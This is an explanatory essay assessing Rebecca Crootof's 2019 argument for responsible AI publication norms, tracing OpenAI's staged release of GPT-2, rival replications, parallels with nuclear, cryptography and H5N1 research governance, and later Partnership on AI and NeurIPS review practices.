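# Rebecca Crootof's 2019 essay on publication norms for AI research, and how it has held up

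## What was the dispute over GPT-2 that prompted the essay?

Publication norms are a research community's expectations about what to publish, when, and to whom. Nuclear scientists, biologists and cryptographers have long argued over theirs, because some of their results can help people do harm. On 24 October 2019 the law and security site Lawfare published *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, an essay by Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond. Crootof (2019) urged AI researchers to debate and settle norms of their own, starting from the case of GPT-2, a text-generating program. The San Francisco laboratory OpenAI had announced GPT-2 in February and still had not released it in full. It published the last and largest version twelve days after the essay appeared. Crootof had commented on a draft of OpenAI's announcement, for which OpenAI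 thanked her, and she thanked two of the announcement's authors, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, for conversations that informed her essay.

### GPT-2 and the custom of sharing

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages, collected from links that Reddit users had upvoted. A user types a few lines, and the model continues them one word at a time. In OpenAI's best-known sample, the model turned a two-sentence prompt about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes into a news story featuring a biologist from the University of La Paz. Getting a good sample took a few tries. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of 14 February, estimated that about half the attempts on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable. The model did worse on technical subjects and sometimes described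 physically impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

Such a model is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units whose connections each have a number, called a parameter or weight. Training adjusts these weights automatically to gradually improve the model's predictions. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. The weights are central to any argument about release because they hold the result of the expensive computation done in training. A competent reader can learn from a paper how to build the model, and the training code saves some work, but anyone who has the weights can run or modify the model without training it first.

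In 2019 machine-learning researchers expected one another to post all of this online. Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with members of the field, gives the scientific reasons. Code lets other people rerun an experiment, and since no paper can describe billions of parameters, the best description of a model is the model itself. Colleagues could also build on shared work straight away. Crootof adds that early leaders of the field deliberately created this norm of openness.

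### The release, February to November 2019

OpenAI openly broke with the custom. It published a paper, a small version of GPT-2 and the code for generating text with it, but withheld the dataset, the training code and the weights of the larger versions. It feared that people would use the larger versions to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It conceded that other researchers could reproduce the work, but argued that withholding the model would limit who could do so at first and give the field time for discussion.

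Preventing misuse was only part of OpenAI's motive. A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane interviewed under the pseudonym Cameron, said the decision was also "a symbolic thing". Cameron reasoned that progress was fast, and that if norms did not begin to change while this still looked like a joke, the field would not be ready in five years, when it would matter. OpenAI's staff also wanted to speak first. In January, Google researchers had listed generating long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a related design, and Cameron did not expect Google to be unusually cautious.

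In May, OpenAI named its method "staged release," which meant publishing a family of models gradually so that people could study each one and its effects before the next came out. It combined this with private sharing, giving selected partners the larger models early.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version, in parameters | Size as OpenAI first gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 117 million |
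| May | 355 million | 345 million |
| August | 774 million | 762 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |

Crootof's essay uses the earlier figures, which refer to the same models.

### What nine months of testing found

OpenAI named four research partners, including Cornell University, where Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain compared GPT-2's articles with journalism. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen which samples the readers saw, to imitate a real disinformation operation, so the 72% reflects the combined work of the model and a human editor.

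A later Cornell survey asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. In November OpenAI cited the small gain between the last two as a reason to release the full model. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because OpenAI itself had released the 774-million version in August. A laboratory could defend almost any series of releases this way, provided each step was small. The full model's gain over the 355-million version, released in May, was 0.84 points.

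Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism studied deliberate abuse of GPT-2. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a narrower body of text) for four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could produce synthetic propaganda for each position, which shows that the misuse was feasible, but not whether any extremist group wanted such a tool or would have gained much over writing its own material.

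OpenAI built a classifier that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but thought a detector in actual use would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. If a website received a million posts written by people, a detector that erred on 5% of them would wrongly flag 50,000. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag 1,000. OpenAI also found that larger models' text was harder to classify and that fine-tuning a model lowered accuracy further. It published the detector anyway to help researchers, and acknowledged that adversaries could use it to practise evasion.

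OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had found people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because monitoring public forums only finds people who discuss their plans there. A government agency or a commercial spammer could have downloaded the 774-million-parameter version in August without telling anyone, and with detection rates of 95%, its output might have gone unnoticed. OpenAI admitted that it could not be aware of all threats. For most of the nine months, the public had only the smaller models, whose record provided little evidence about how the largest would be used.

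### The objections

Some critics accused OpenAI of abandoning openness and suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI". Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, made the fullest argument of this kind in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He argued that society has to restrict destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once the public knows about them. Stalin could deceive people by erasing his enemies from photographs because few knew that photographs could be altered, whereas everybody now knows about Photoshop. Zhang also worried that other laboratories would copy OpenAI's secrecy and that outsiders would be unable to check results. He would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date.

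He supported his case by claiming that GPT-2's unselected output was much worse than the showcase samples, but he had linked to the wrong page, and according to a correction the raw samples were much closer in quality. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, rejected the Photoshop comparison, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. The Photoshop argument does seem to fit a single striking forgery best. Much of what OpenAI feared was bulk material such as spam and fake posts, and readers' general scepticism is less help against large amounts of it.

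Some researchers dismissed the affair as a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Shevlane argues that in this field, warning that a model is dangerous is hard to distinguish from claiming credit for it, because both imply that its capabilities are new and powerful. Researchers who saw GPT-2 as an incremental advance in a crowded line of work thought OpenAI was boasting. One joked on Twitter that the model was "dangerous now" because it had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points.

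Critics also complained that withholding the model was useless or harmful. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release was not particularly useful for work so easy to replicate, though it might set a useful precedent. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate, argued that models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting their own output, so secrecy slowed defenders more than imitators. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, traced this reasoning to computer security, where researchers who find a software flaw usually publish it after giving the vendor time to write a fix. They doubted that the lesson applies to models like GPT-2, because a software patch is often quick to write, closes the hole completely and reaches users automatically, while nothing comparable helps the public tell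 true text from false. They also rejected the excuse that someone else will publish anyway, since every laboratory can make it, and argued that researchers should ask what the whole field ought to do.

OpenAI replied that GPT-2 mattered less than its successors. Clark, its policy director, said that a field hoping to build artificial general intelligence would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that where none existed, "you have to generate [your own] evidence". In November OpenAI admitted that other groups had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its schedule to give the community a test case of a complete staged release. This answers fairly well the complaint that GPT-2 was too weak or too easy to copy, because a test case does not require a dangerous model. It is a weaker answer to the charge of alarmism, because in February OpenAI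 had justified its decision by the harm GPT-2 might do, and much of the press coverage took up the idea of research too dangerous to release.

### Who held back and who published

Several groups followed OpenAI's lead, though not always because they agreed with it. Hugging Face, a company committed to open-source AI, trained its own GPT-2 and announced in May that it would release no model bigger than OpenAI had. One of its staff told Shevlane that releasing a bigger one would have been unfair to OpenAI, given how much Hugging Face had borrowed from it. The Israeli company AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator. It thought the fake-news risk was overstated, but deferred out of respect for colleagues who had considered it. Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and kept the weights private, which Cameron attributed to fear of bad publicity.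 But Nvidia did publish the training code, which made it easier for anyone with enough hardware to build a similar model.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would release it on 1 July unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on the project, using free computing time from Google that he valued at around $43,000. Clark and two colleagues talked to him for an hour about misuse but did not persuade him. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of very advanced AI, then told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that a habit of caution mattered for future systems. Leahy decided not to release the model. In *The Hacker Learns to Trust* he wrote that the field needed accepted safety norms before anyone made something truly dangerous, and that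 nobody should be ridiculed for delaying a release.

Leahy gave up less than it appeared, because his copy performed worse than GPT-2. In *Addendum*, a short follow-up, he reported that GPT-2 scored 8.63 on the LAMBADA benchmark and his copy scored 109.47, where lower scores mean better prediction. He doubted that his copy could generate text even as well as the smallest GPT-2. Crootof nonetheless wrote in October that he had "independently replicated" the full model. Leahy also did not stay convinced that delay was wise. EleutherAI, a group he later co-founded, argued in *Why release a large language model* that delaying the release of language models does not solve the problem of attacks on public knowledge.

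Grover, a model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, is an example of how weak the restraint could be. The team built it in about two months to generate fake news, so that they could study how to detect it. In May they published the training code and the smaller models but withheld the largest from the public. Researchers could still get it by email, and Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that he vetted them only by searching for the sender's name on Google. Zellers believed the real danger was keeping such models from people working on defences. In September the team released the largest Grover to everyone, reasoning that comparable models were already public.

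By then a substitute for the full GPT-2 was online. In August Cohen and Aaron Gokaslan, two master's students at Brown with no experience in language modelling, adapted Grover's code, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and posted the weights. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported results similar to OpenAI's on most datasets and put the cost of one training run at about $50,000 in cloud computing. They said they had tried several times to reach GPT-2's authors, without success. Google had supplied the computing here too. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the company wanted papers that showed off its chips, and that a patient person could have done the job for under $10,000. By 2024 the cost of training a model of that class had fallen to around $20, according to Willison's *GPT-2 five years later*.

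In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters that let users specify the style of its text, including that of a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories. Salesforce's chief scientist, Richard Socher, had earlier criticised OpenAI, arguing that such models were not dangerous. He now accepted that they were dangerous but still argued for access, saying that defenders needed it.

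Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. It kept malicious actors from downloading anything close to the full model for roughly four to seven months. Crootof gives a more favorable account of the same months, crediting OpenAI with influencing Hugging Face, AI21, Leahy and the makers of Grover. Every laboratory and researcher she names as responding to GPT-2 held something back. She doesn't mention CTRL or the Brown replication, which was two months old when she published, and she cites Grover as a case of restraint although its largest version had been public since September. These omissions matter to her argument because a norm's strength depends on the people who ignore it as well as on those who comply. Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the full GPT-2 in November.

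## What does the essay argue, and do its arguments hold?

Crootof studies technology law, international law and torts, the branch of law that deals with compensation for harm. She was close to the people whose decision she discussed. She had co-written a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI with Brundage and Clark, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's final report on GPT-2, thanks her for feedback. These ties may partly explain why her account of the staged release is kinder than Shevlane's.

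Crootof argues that researchers need to agree on principles before the next hard case arrives, whether or not OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-2. Her reason is that markets and politics favour a decision's benefits, which are often immediate and concrete, over its risks, which may be distant and spread over many people. A team that first considers whether to release a model after finishing it has a stake in the answer. In October 2019 she could name only three documents that recognised limited release as sometimes right: OpenAI's charter, a draft checklist from a European Union expert group, and the malicious-use report, which she had helped write.

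This is a good argument for having a rule, but not specifically for a restrictive one. "Always publish" is also a principle people can agree on in advance, and the field more or less had it already. The case for restriction has to come from the factors she wants researchers to weigh.

### The ten factors

Crootof lists ten factors but does not work through them for GPT-2. The table applies them to the 1.5-billion-parameter version, using what people outside OpenAI could have known in October 2019.

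| Factor | What researchers should consider | The full GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | Accidents, deliberate misuse, indirect effects on society | Fake news, impersonation and spam; biased text that nobody intended; readers losing trust in genuine writing |
| Harmed subject | People, groups, institutions, other living things, the environment | Victims of fraud; groups that the model stereotypes; public debate |
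| Type | Physical, mental, economic or other; concentrated or diffuse | Mostly diffuse damage to public information, with some financial loss |
| Magnitude | How much damage, to how many, and whether anyone can measure it | Unknown |
| Likelihood | How probable the harm is, and what resources an attacker needs | Some talk of misuse but no known tools; a similar model was free to download |
| Time frame | How soon harm might come, and whether there is time to prepare | Spam could start at once; better detectors would take longer |
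| Permanence | Fleeting or lasting | A fake story might fade quickly; lost trust might not |
| Response | Whether anyone can limit, reverse or insure against the harm | Detectors existed but made many errors |
| Information and power asymmetries | Whether victims would learn of the harm, trace it and get redress | Readers would rarely know that a model wrote a text, or who ran it |
| Opportunity costs | What society loses if researchers do not publish | Better writing aids and code completion; research on detection and bias |

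The list covers issues that OpenAI, which had concentrated on misuse and bias, discussed less. The row on asymmetries is the most useful. Someone who reads a fabricated product review will normally never find out it was fake, so a laboratory can learn very little from a lack of complaints. The row on magnitude raises a problem for everyone in the dispute, because the Cornell surveys measured how credible GPT-2's text seemed, but nobody had measured how much damage credible text does. On response, Solaiman and colleagues report results for a simple detector from May that tried to distinguish the full model's output from human writing, a task where guessing would score 50%. Its accuracy was 74% when the model sampled from all possible words and 93% when it sampled from only the 40 most likely.

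Completing Crootof's table does not settle whether to publish, because she gives the factors no weights and sets no threshold. Two researchers could agree on every entry and still reach different decisions. One who cares most about likelihood would release the model, since the Brown students' copy was already online, while one who cares most about permanence and asymmetries could withhold it. Crootof mentions DREAD, a method that scores an attack's damage, reliability, ease of exploitation, number of affected users and ease of discovery, but she does not propose scores herself. She also has no factor for precedent, although OpenAI's best argument was that a weak model gave the field practice for stronger ones.

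Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, give a fuller account of what a publication norm needs: a range of release options, rules for when to use each, a process for deciding, a choice of who takes part, and someone to manage and fund the work. Crootof's factors help with when to use each option but leave most of the rest open. Whittlestone and Ovadya also point out that researchers already hold things back. Few publish a system that others can run immediately, often for practical or commercial reasons. If so, the field was never as open as either side in the GPT-2 dispute tended to suggest, and part of setting a norm is deciding which reasons for withholding are good.

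### Who should decide, and why would anyone comply?

Crootof calls the question of who should decide critical but does not answer it. Her candidates include the research team, its institution, independent boards, governments and international organisations, and she suspects that different harms may need different bodies. Those with the most knowledge tend to be less independent, since the team that understands the model best also has the most to gain from the decision. Google had already settled the question for itself with a review process that it runs alone. Whittlestone and Ovadya quote its statement that it reviews research for possible abuse before sharing it.

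She is more specific about incentives. Peer reviewers could ask authors about risks. Laboratories could carry out algorithmic impact assessments, structured studies of the harm a system might do. Courts and legislatures could make developers liable for harm. Governments and charities could attach risk assessments to their grants and contracts. She also suggests tax incentives.

Her own ninth factor counts against liability, because a victim who cannot trace a fake article to its source has nobody to sue. Grant conditions miss privately funded research. American rules on dangerous pathogens work through such conditions, and Epstein (2025) explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that they cover only research the government funds. Covering private work would require new regulations or a new law. This gap would matter more in AI, where companies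 such as Google, Nvidia and Salesforce were building the large models with their own money. Peer review usually comes after the work is finished. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest assessing risk at the start of a project, as ethics boards do for experiments on people, though they admit that this is hard for methods with so many possible uses.

### Can AI borrow other fields' rules?

Crootof says there is "no need to reinvent the wheel", because researchers in nuclear science, the life sciences and cryptography have long worked on norms for releasing dangerous results. She does not describe any of that work. AI researchers can find plenty of warnings in the history of those fields, but few rules they could simply adopt.

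In the spring of 1939, a group of nuclear physicists around Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing on uranium fission. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the atomic bomb project, leading American and British physicists agreed but Frédéric Joliot of France refused, apparently because an American journal had received a letter on the subject before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Publication continued freely for about another year. A second attempt succeeded in 1940, when journal editors sent doubtful papers to a committee of scientists, which advised them whether to print. This system was also voluntary, but it relied on editors, and the war soon took most American physicists into military work anyway. Machine-learning researchers post their own papers and code without going through an editor.

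In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, wrote from his home address to warn the organisers of a symposium that presenting new encryption schemes might break arms-export law. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the compromise that cryptographers and the agency later reached. Authors could send the NSA a manuscript when they submitted it to a journal, and they were free to ignore its advice. By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through the system. The agency raised concerns about two, and all parties were satisfied with the outcome. Wallerstein doubted that the system would transfer easily to other fields. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers who mostly knew one another and published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA used cryptography itself and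 could judge what a paper was worth. Machine learning in 2019 had thousands of researchers and no agency in that position.

The closest parallel to GPT-2 comes from influenza research. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infected humans but had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, what to do. The board could not legally compel the journals, but it unanimously advised them to print the conclusions and leave out the methods and other details that would let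 someone repeat the work.

The advice lasted about three months. The official statements reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) show why. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 people, including the researchers. The group concluded that redaction was not viable because public health laboratories needed the details to watch for dangerous mutations, and nobody had a secure way to send the details only to those laboratories. Some participants added that the techniques were so widely used that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

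In March the board read revised manuscripts and reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought that the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne. The minority thought that Fouchier's mutations did, and that his paper would enable misuse in the near term. The board members were specialists with an agreed definition of worrying research and a framework for weighing risks against benefits, but they still disagreed about the central fact, and a list of factors would not have helped them much. The American health secretary accepted the majority's view in April, while the Dutch government was still doing its own review.

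AI laboratories do have one advantage over the virologists. The NSABB urged the government to build a mechanism for sharing sensitive findings with people who needed them. OpenAI already had a small one for GPT-2, a secure interface through which partners could generate text from a larger model without receiving the weights. But arranging access was slow, as Solaiman and colleagues describe extensive negotiations with prospective partners and say they found no approach they could standardise.

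The influenza dispute also led to the kind of threshold that Crootof's list lacks. A policy that the US government issued in March 2012 required special scrutiny of any project that involved at least one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and could reasonably be expected to produce at least one of seven effects, such as making an agent spread more easily. Epstein notes that the policy would have covered the ferret experiments when the teams first proposed them. It applied before funding, when refusing was still easy. AI researchers in 2019 could have copied this structure, but they had no accepted list of dangerous capabilities to put in it. The rules in biology weren't settled either, and the government added to or replaced them several times, most recently in Epstein's account in May 2024. Crootof is right if she means only that AI researchers should study these fields, but they would still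 have had to develop most of their norms themselves.

### When does publishing help defenders?

Shevlane and Dafoe explain why disclosure rules that work in one field often work poorly in another. A publication gives knowledge to both attackers and defenders, so its effect on security depends on who gains more. Attackers gain most when they are skilled enough to use a result but could not have discovered it themselves, which the paper calls the "Goldilocks zone". In a release, a new idea matters most to the most capable attackers, code to the less skilled, and weights to those who cannot afford to train a model.

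Publishing a flaw helps defenders if a fix exists and is easy to distribute, as is usually true for software. Other kinds of flaws may have no such fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. The imbalance is extreme for nuclear weapons, because a published centrifuge design does nothing to help people protect themselves from an attack.

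Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often resembles the problem with locks more than the problem with software, because it exploits useful social habits. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone, and nobody can send out a patch for people's habit of identifying one another by voice. Detecting fakes helps only partly. When Grover's developers filtered its articles through their own detector, the ones that got through were harder to catch. The most likely defenders also include companies such as Facebook, whose researchers might well have made the same discovery even if nobody had published it.

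They tentatively conclude that publishing makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. They do not count cases, so nobody can say how large the fraction is. They also leave out accidents, structural risks and the ordinary benefits of open science. They do establish the narrower but quite useful point that a researcher who defends a release by analogy with software flaws has to show that a fix exists and that people will adopt it. This gives Crootof's "response" factor a definite role, which her list does not give it.

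### The pretext problem

If a norm allows secrecy for safety's sake, people who want secrecy for other reasons can cite safety too. Crootof calls this the pretext problem. A company, for example, might exaggerate a model's dangers to protect a commercial advantage. She replies that openness comes in degrees. A laboratory that withholds a model can still publish what the model does and its reasons for withholding it, and outsiders can compare the stated risk with what the laboratory stands to gain. If the reasons fail "the laugh test", critics will say so, and the resulting debate will help define the norm.

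GPT-2 gives this some support. OpenAI had published raw samples, so The Gradient could correct Hugh Zhang's mistake about their quality. But text quality is easy to check. Without the larger model, outsiders could not properly test the claim that mattered, which was that it would add significantly to fraud or propaganda. For Crootof's reply to work, people with no stake in the answer need access to the withheld system and the freedom to publish what they find. The laboratory also has to lose something if its reasons turn out to be weak. OpenAI's four research partnerships partly met these conditions, but OpenAI chose the partners itself. Even a credible safety reason may not be the laboratory's real one, since the same decision can serve both safety and profit.

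Sometimes a laboratory cannot fully explain why it is withholding research, because an exact account of the danger would help attackers. Under the cryptographers' scheme, the NSA likewise had to explain its objections only "to the extent feasible". But as Wallerstein describes it, an author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the agency's director and three by the president's science adviser. Crootof proposes nothing similar and relies on public criticism. Whittlestone and Ovadya want established institutions to govern publication decisions, so that laboratories cannot use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. This deals with false excuses better than Crootof's approach does, though they leave the design of those institutions to others.

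### Irreversibility and the rival laboratory

Crootof argues for caution because a laboratory can publish later but cannot take back a release, and because nobody can foresee every misuse. This reasoning alone would justify withholding almost anything, so she warns against a strong version of the precautionary principle, the idea that one should not act while serious harm remains possible, because it would paralyse useful research.

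An invented example shows how these considerations interact. Suppose releasing a model now brings a benefit of 10 and a 5% chance of a harm of 300. The expected harm is 15, so releasing it has a net value of −5. Suppose waiting cuts the benefit to 8 but reveals whether the model is harmful, and the laboratory never releases it if it is. Waiting is then worth 95% of 8, or 7.6. If a rival is sure to release the same model in the meantime, the world suffers the expected harm of 15 anyway, and waiting is worth 7.6 − 15 = −7.4.

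| The laboratory's choice | If rivals wait | If a rival releases the model |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | −5 | −5 |
| Wait and test | 7.6 | −7.4 |
| Never release | 0 | −15 |

If rivals wait, the first column supports both halves of Crootof's position, because waiting is better than both immediate release and the blanket refusal she calls paralysis. Its advantage comes entirely from what the laboratory learns. If the laboratory learned nothing, waiting would be worth 8 − 15 = −7, which is worse than releasing at once, and OpenAI learned rather little about the largest GPT-2 during its nine-month delay.

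In the second column, waiting does worse than immediate release, which supports the excuse that somebody else will publish anyway. The excuse is weaker than it looks because the figures count only the benefits of the laboratory's own release. If the rival's release brought the public the same benefits, the total would be −5 whatever the first laboratory did, and waiting would be no worse than releasing immediately. Even on the figures as they stand, waiting remains the better choice until the chance of a rival release passes 84%.

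Shevlane and Dafoe ask what the whole field ought to do. Here it should wait, because the field gets 7.6 if everyone waits and −5 if everyone releases. But a laboratory that waits while a rival releases ends up with −7.4, so it needs some assurance about what the others will do. The best argument for a publication norm is that it can provide that assurance. Shared expectations might be enough among laboratories that care about the total harm, because none of them gains by releasing early if the rest wait. But a laboratory that counts only its own benefit gets 10 by releasing immediately and 8 by waiting, so it releases whatever its rivals do. For that laboratory, Crootof would need the liability rules and funding conditions as well.

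## Did AI researchers adopt the norms she called for?

AI researchers have adopted some of the norms Crootof called for. The big machine-learning conferences now make authors consider the harm their work might do, which she wanted. But the conferences seldom ask anyone to withhold anything, and they have no control over research that a company publishes on its own website.

### What researchers thought in 2019

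Crootof wrote that the field had no agreement about researchers' publication obligations, but a survey that closed 11 days before her essay appeared suggests she had more support than this implies. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's leading conferences. Of these, 524 (17%) answered at least some of the questions. The survey defined pre-publication review as a strong norm or policy of seriously discussing the ethics of publishing. Among respondents, 59% agreed that research institutions should practise it, but only 20% agreed strongly.

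The survey also asked how openly researchers should share each part of their work. Each respondent rated three of the seven parts on a six-level scale, where the highest level meant that researchers must share that part every time. For a high-level description of the methods, 84% chose the highest level, but only 22% did for the trained model. Most respondents thought researchers should be encouraged to share models, not required to. By this measure, most AI researchers did not consider the custom that OpenAI broke with GPT-2 to be binding. The figures are rough because the response rate was low. Researchers can also support a discussion before publication without committing to withhold the result.

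### From a dinner to a white paper

The Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, tried to turn such attitudes into norms. In March 2019, a few weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-2, the Partnership and OpenAI held a dinner where guests acted as the review panel of an imaginary company. They had to decide whether to publish an invented breakthrough, such as a way to generate video or find software flaws automatically, together with its code, data and trained model. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, 2019) concluded that one laboratory probably could not suppress a result, so it made more sense to ask what defenders could do with a delay of months or years.

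An unscientific poll of 20 researchers afterwards found no consensus. Some favoured openness in almost all cases, some wanted review before publication, and others preferred sharing within trusted groups. But Leibowicz and colleagues did find agreement that if the field restricted research, it should have common rules rather than leave each organisation to design its own. Crootof reached much the same conclusion that October.

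The Partnership on AI then set up a project on publication norms, and its web page recommends her essay as background. The page also covers practical problems that she did not address. A researcher who delays a paper may lose the credit to a rival, so the Partnership suggested publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text. Nobody can reconstruct the paper from the hash, but once the paper comes out, anyone can check that it matches the hash, which proves that the researcher had it earlier. The Partnership had no similar solution for deciding whom to warn about a threat such as realistic fake video, which no single company can fix.

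In May 2020 the Partnership held two workshops with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit research group. The institute's *Report on Publications Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed weights and a threshold, which Crootof's ten factors lack. Each type of risk would have a weight for how dangerous it is, and each reviewer would score its likelihood from 0 to 5. The conference would multiply each score by its weight, add up the results and average the totals across reviewers. If a paper's average exceeded the threshold, the conference could reject it, send it to outside experts or impose stricter conditions.

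The result depends heavily on the weights, which the institute did not supply. Suppose one paper has a single catastrophic risk with weight 10 and likelihood 1, and another has four minor risks, each with weight 1 and likelihood 3. The first scores 10 and the second 12, so the conference would treat the less dangerous paper as the worse one.

The institute also considered whether strict rules would create a "black market" for rejected research. It thought this unlikely, because researchers in universities and companies need reputable publications to advance their careers.

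### The white paper's six recommendations

The project's main product was *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, a white paper the Partnership on AI published on 6 May 2021. It covers what it calls downstream consequences, the effects research has on society, usually once people apply it.

| Audience | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Individual researchers | Report the work's contribution and motivation, its possible consequences and the computing power it used; make discussion of consequences a normal part of research |
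| Research leaders | Review consequences earlier, starting when a team forms its ideas; commend people who point out possible harm |
| Conferences and journals | Judge how well authors discuss consequences; set up a separate process to judge the risk itself |

Reporting computing power helps other scientists repeat the work and shows how much an attacker would have to spend to build something similar. The Partnership advises authors discussing consequences to focus on what their own paper adds, and to write more when it adds more. A small improvement in face recognition, for example, needs only a short statement that cites an earlier discussion of surveillance. But small steps can add up, an objection that also applies to OpenAI's case for releasing the full GPT-2. The Partnership concedes that a minor advance can push a harmful technology past a tipping point, and leaves such cases to the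 separate risk review.

That separate review is the paper's main design choice. Ordinary peer reviewers would judge only whether the authors had adequately discussed the consequences, much as they judge whether authors know the earlier literature. A panel of experts from several fields would decide whether the risk was serious enough to act on. If it was, the panel would first look for a safer way to publish, such as removing some details, releasing the work in stages or giving the code only to vetted people.

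The two jobs call for different expertise, but the more important reason for separating them is that authors would be tempted to leave out the worst risks if describing them could get a paper rejected. The Partnership therefore wants reviewers to reward thorough discussion of risks, and it warns conferences not to judge a paper's risk solely by what its authors disclose. This probably doesn't remove the temptation altogether, because a reviewer who has just read a detailed description of misuse may be more likely to refer the paper to the panel.

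The Partnership admits several other drawbacks. Peer reviewers are already overstretched, and researchers could come to resent badly designed rules as box-ticking. A completed review might make people think they had found every risk when they had missed a serious one. Authors might understate their contribution to avoid the duty that comes with it. A published discussion of misuse might give criminals ideas, although a conference could require the discussion for review and cut it before publication.

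The white paper focuses less than Crootof's essay on when to withhold research and more on who is responsible for what. It partly answers her question about who should decide. It acknowledges the pretext problem but makes less progress on it. It suggests that authors disclose their funding and any edits their employer made to the paper, but doesn't work out how to enforce this.

The Partnership also left the threshold for restriction to later work. It suggested sorting research into risk levels, like the biosafety levels that laboratories use, and gave an incomplete list of warning signs. GPT-2 would have shown at least two of them, mass production and impersonation, based on OpenAI's description of its dangers. The white paper also left open whether AI needed an advisory body like the American biosecurity board and what rules companies should follow when they deploy products. In 2023, the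 Partnership published guidance on deploying foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other developers build on.

### What the conferences tried

In 2020, a year before the white paper, NeurIPS started its own experiment by requiring every submission to include a broader impact statement on the work's possible good and bad effects on society. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) reports that NeurIPS gave authors little official guidance, and that many were unsure how reviewers would assess what they wrote.

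*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, for instance by stating that the requirement was "not applicable", which NeurIPS allowed for very theoretical work. The rate was 25% for theory papers and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. Authors leaned towards good news, using synonyms of "positive" an average of 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. OpenAI wrote the longest statement, 4,337 words, for its paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. Word counts are a crude measure of how much thought authors gave to their statements, and they do not show whether anyone changed what they released.

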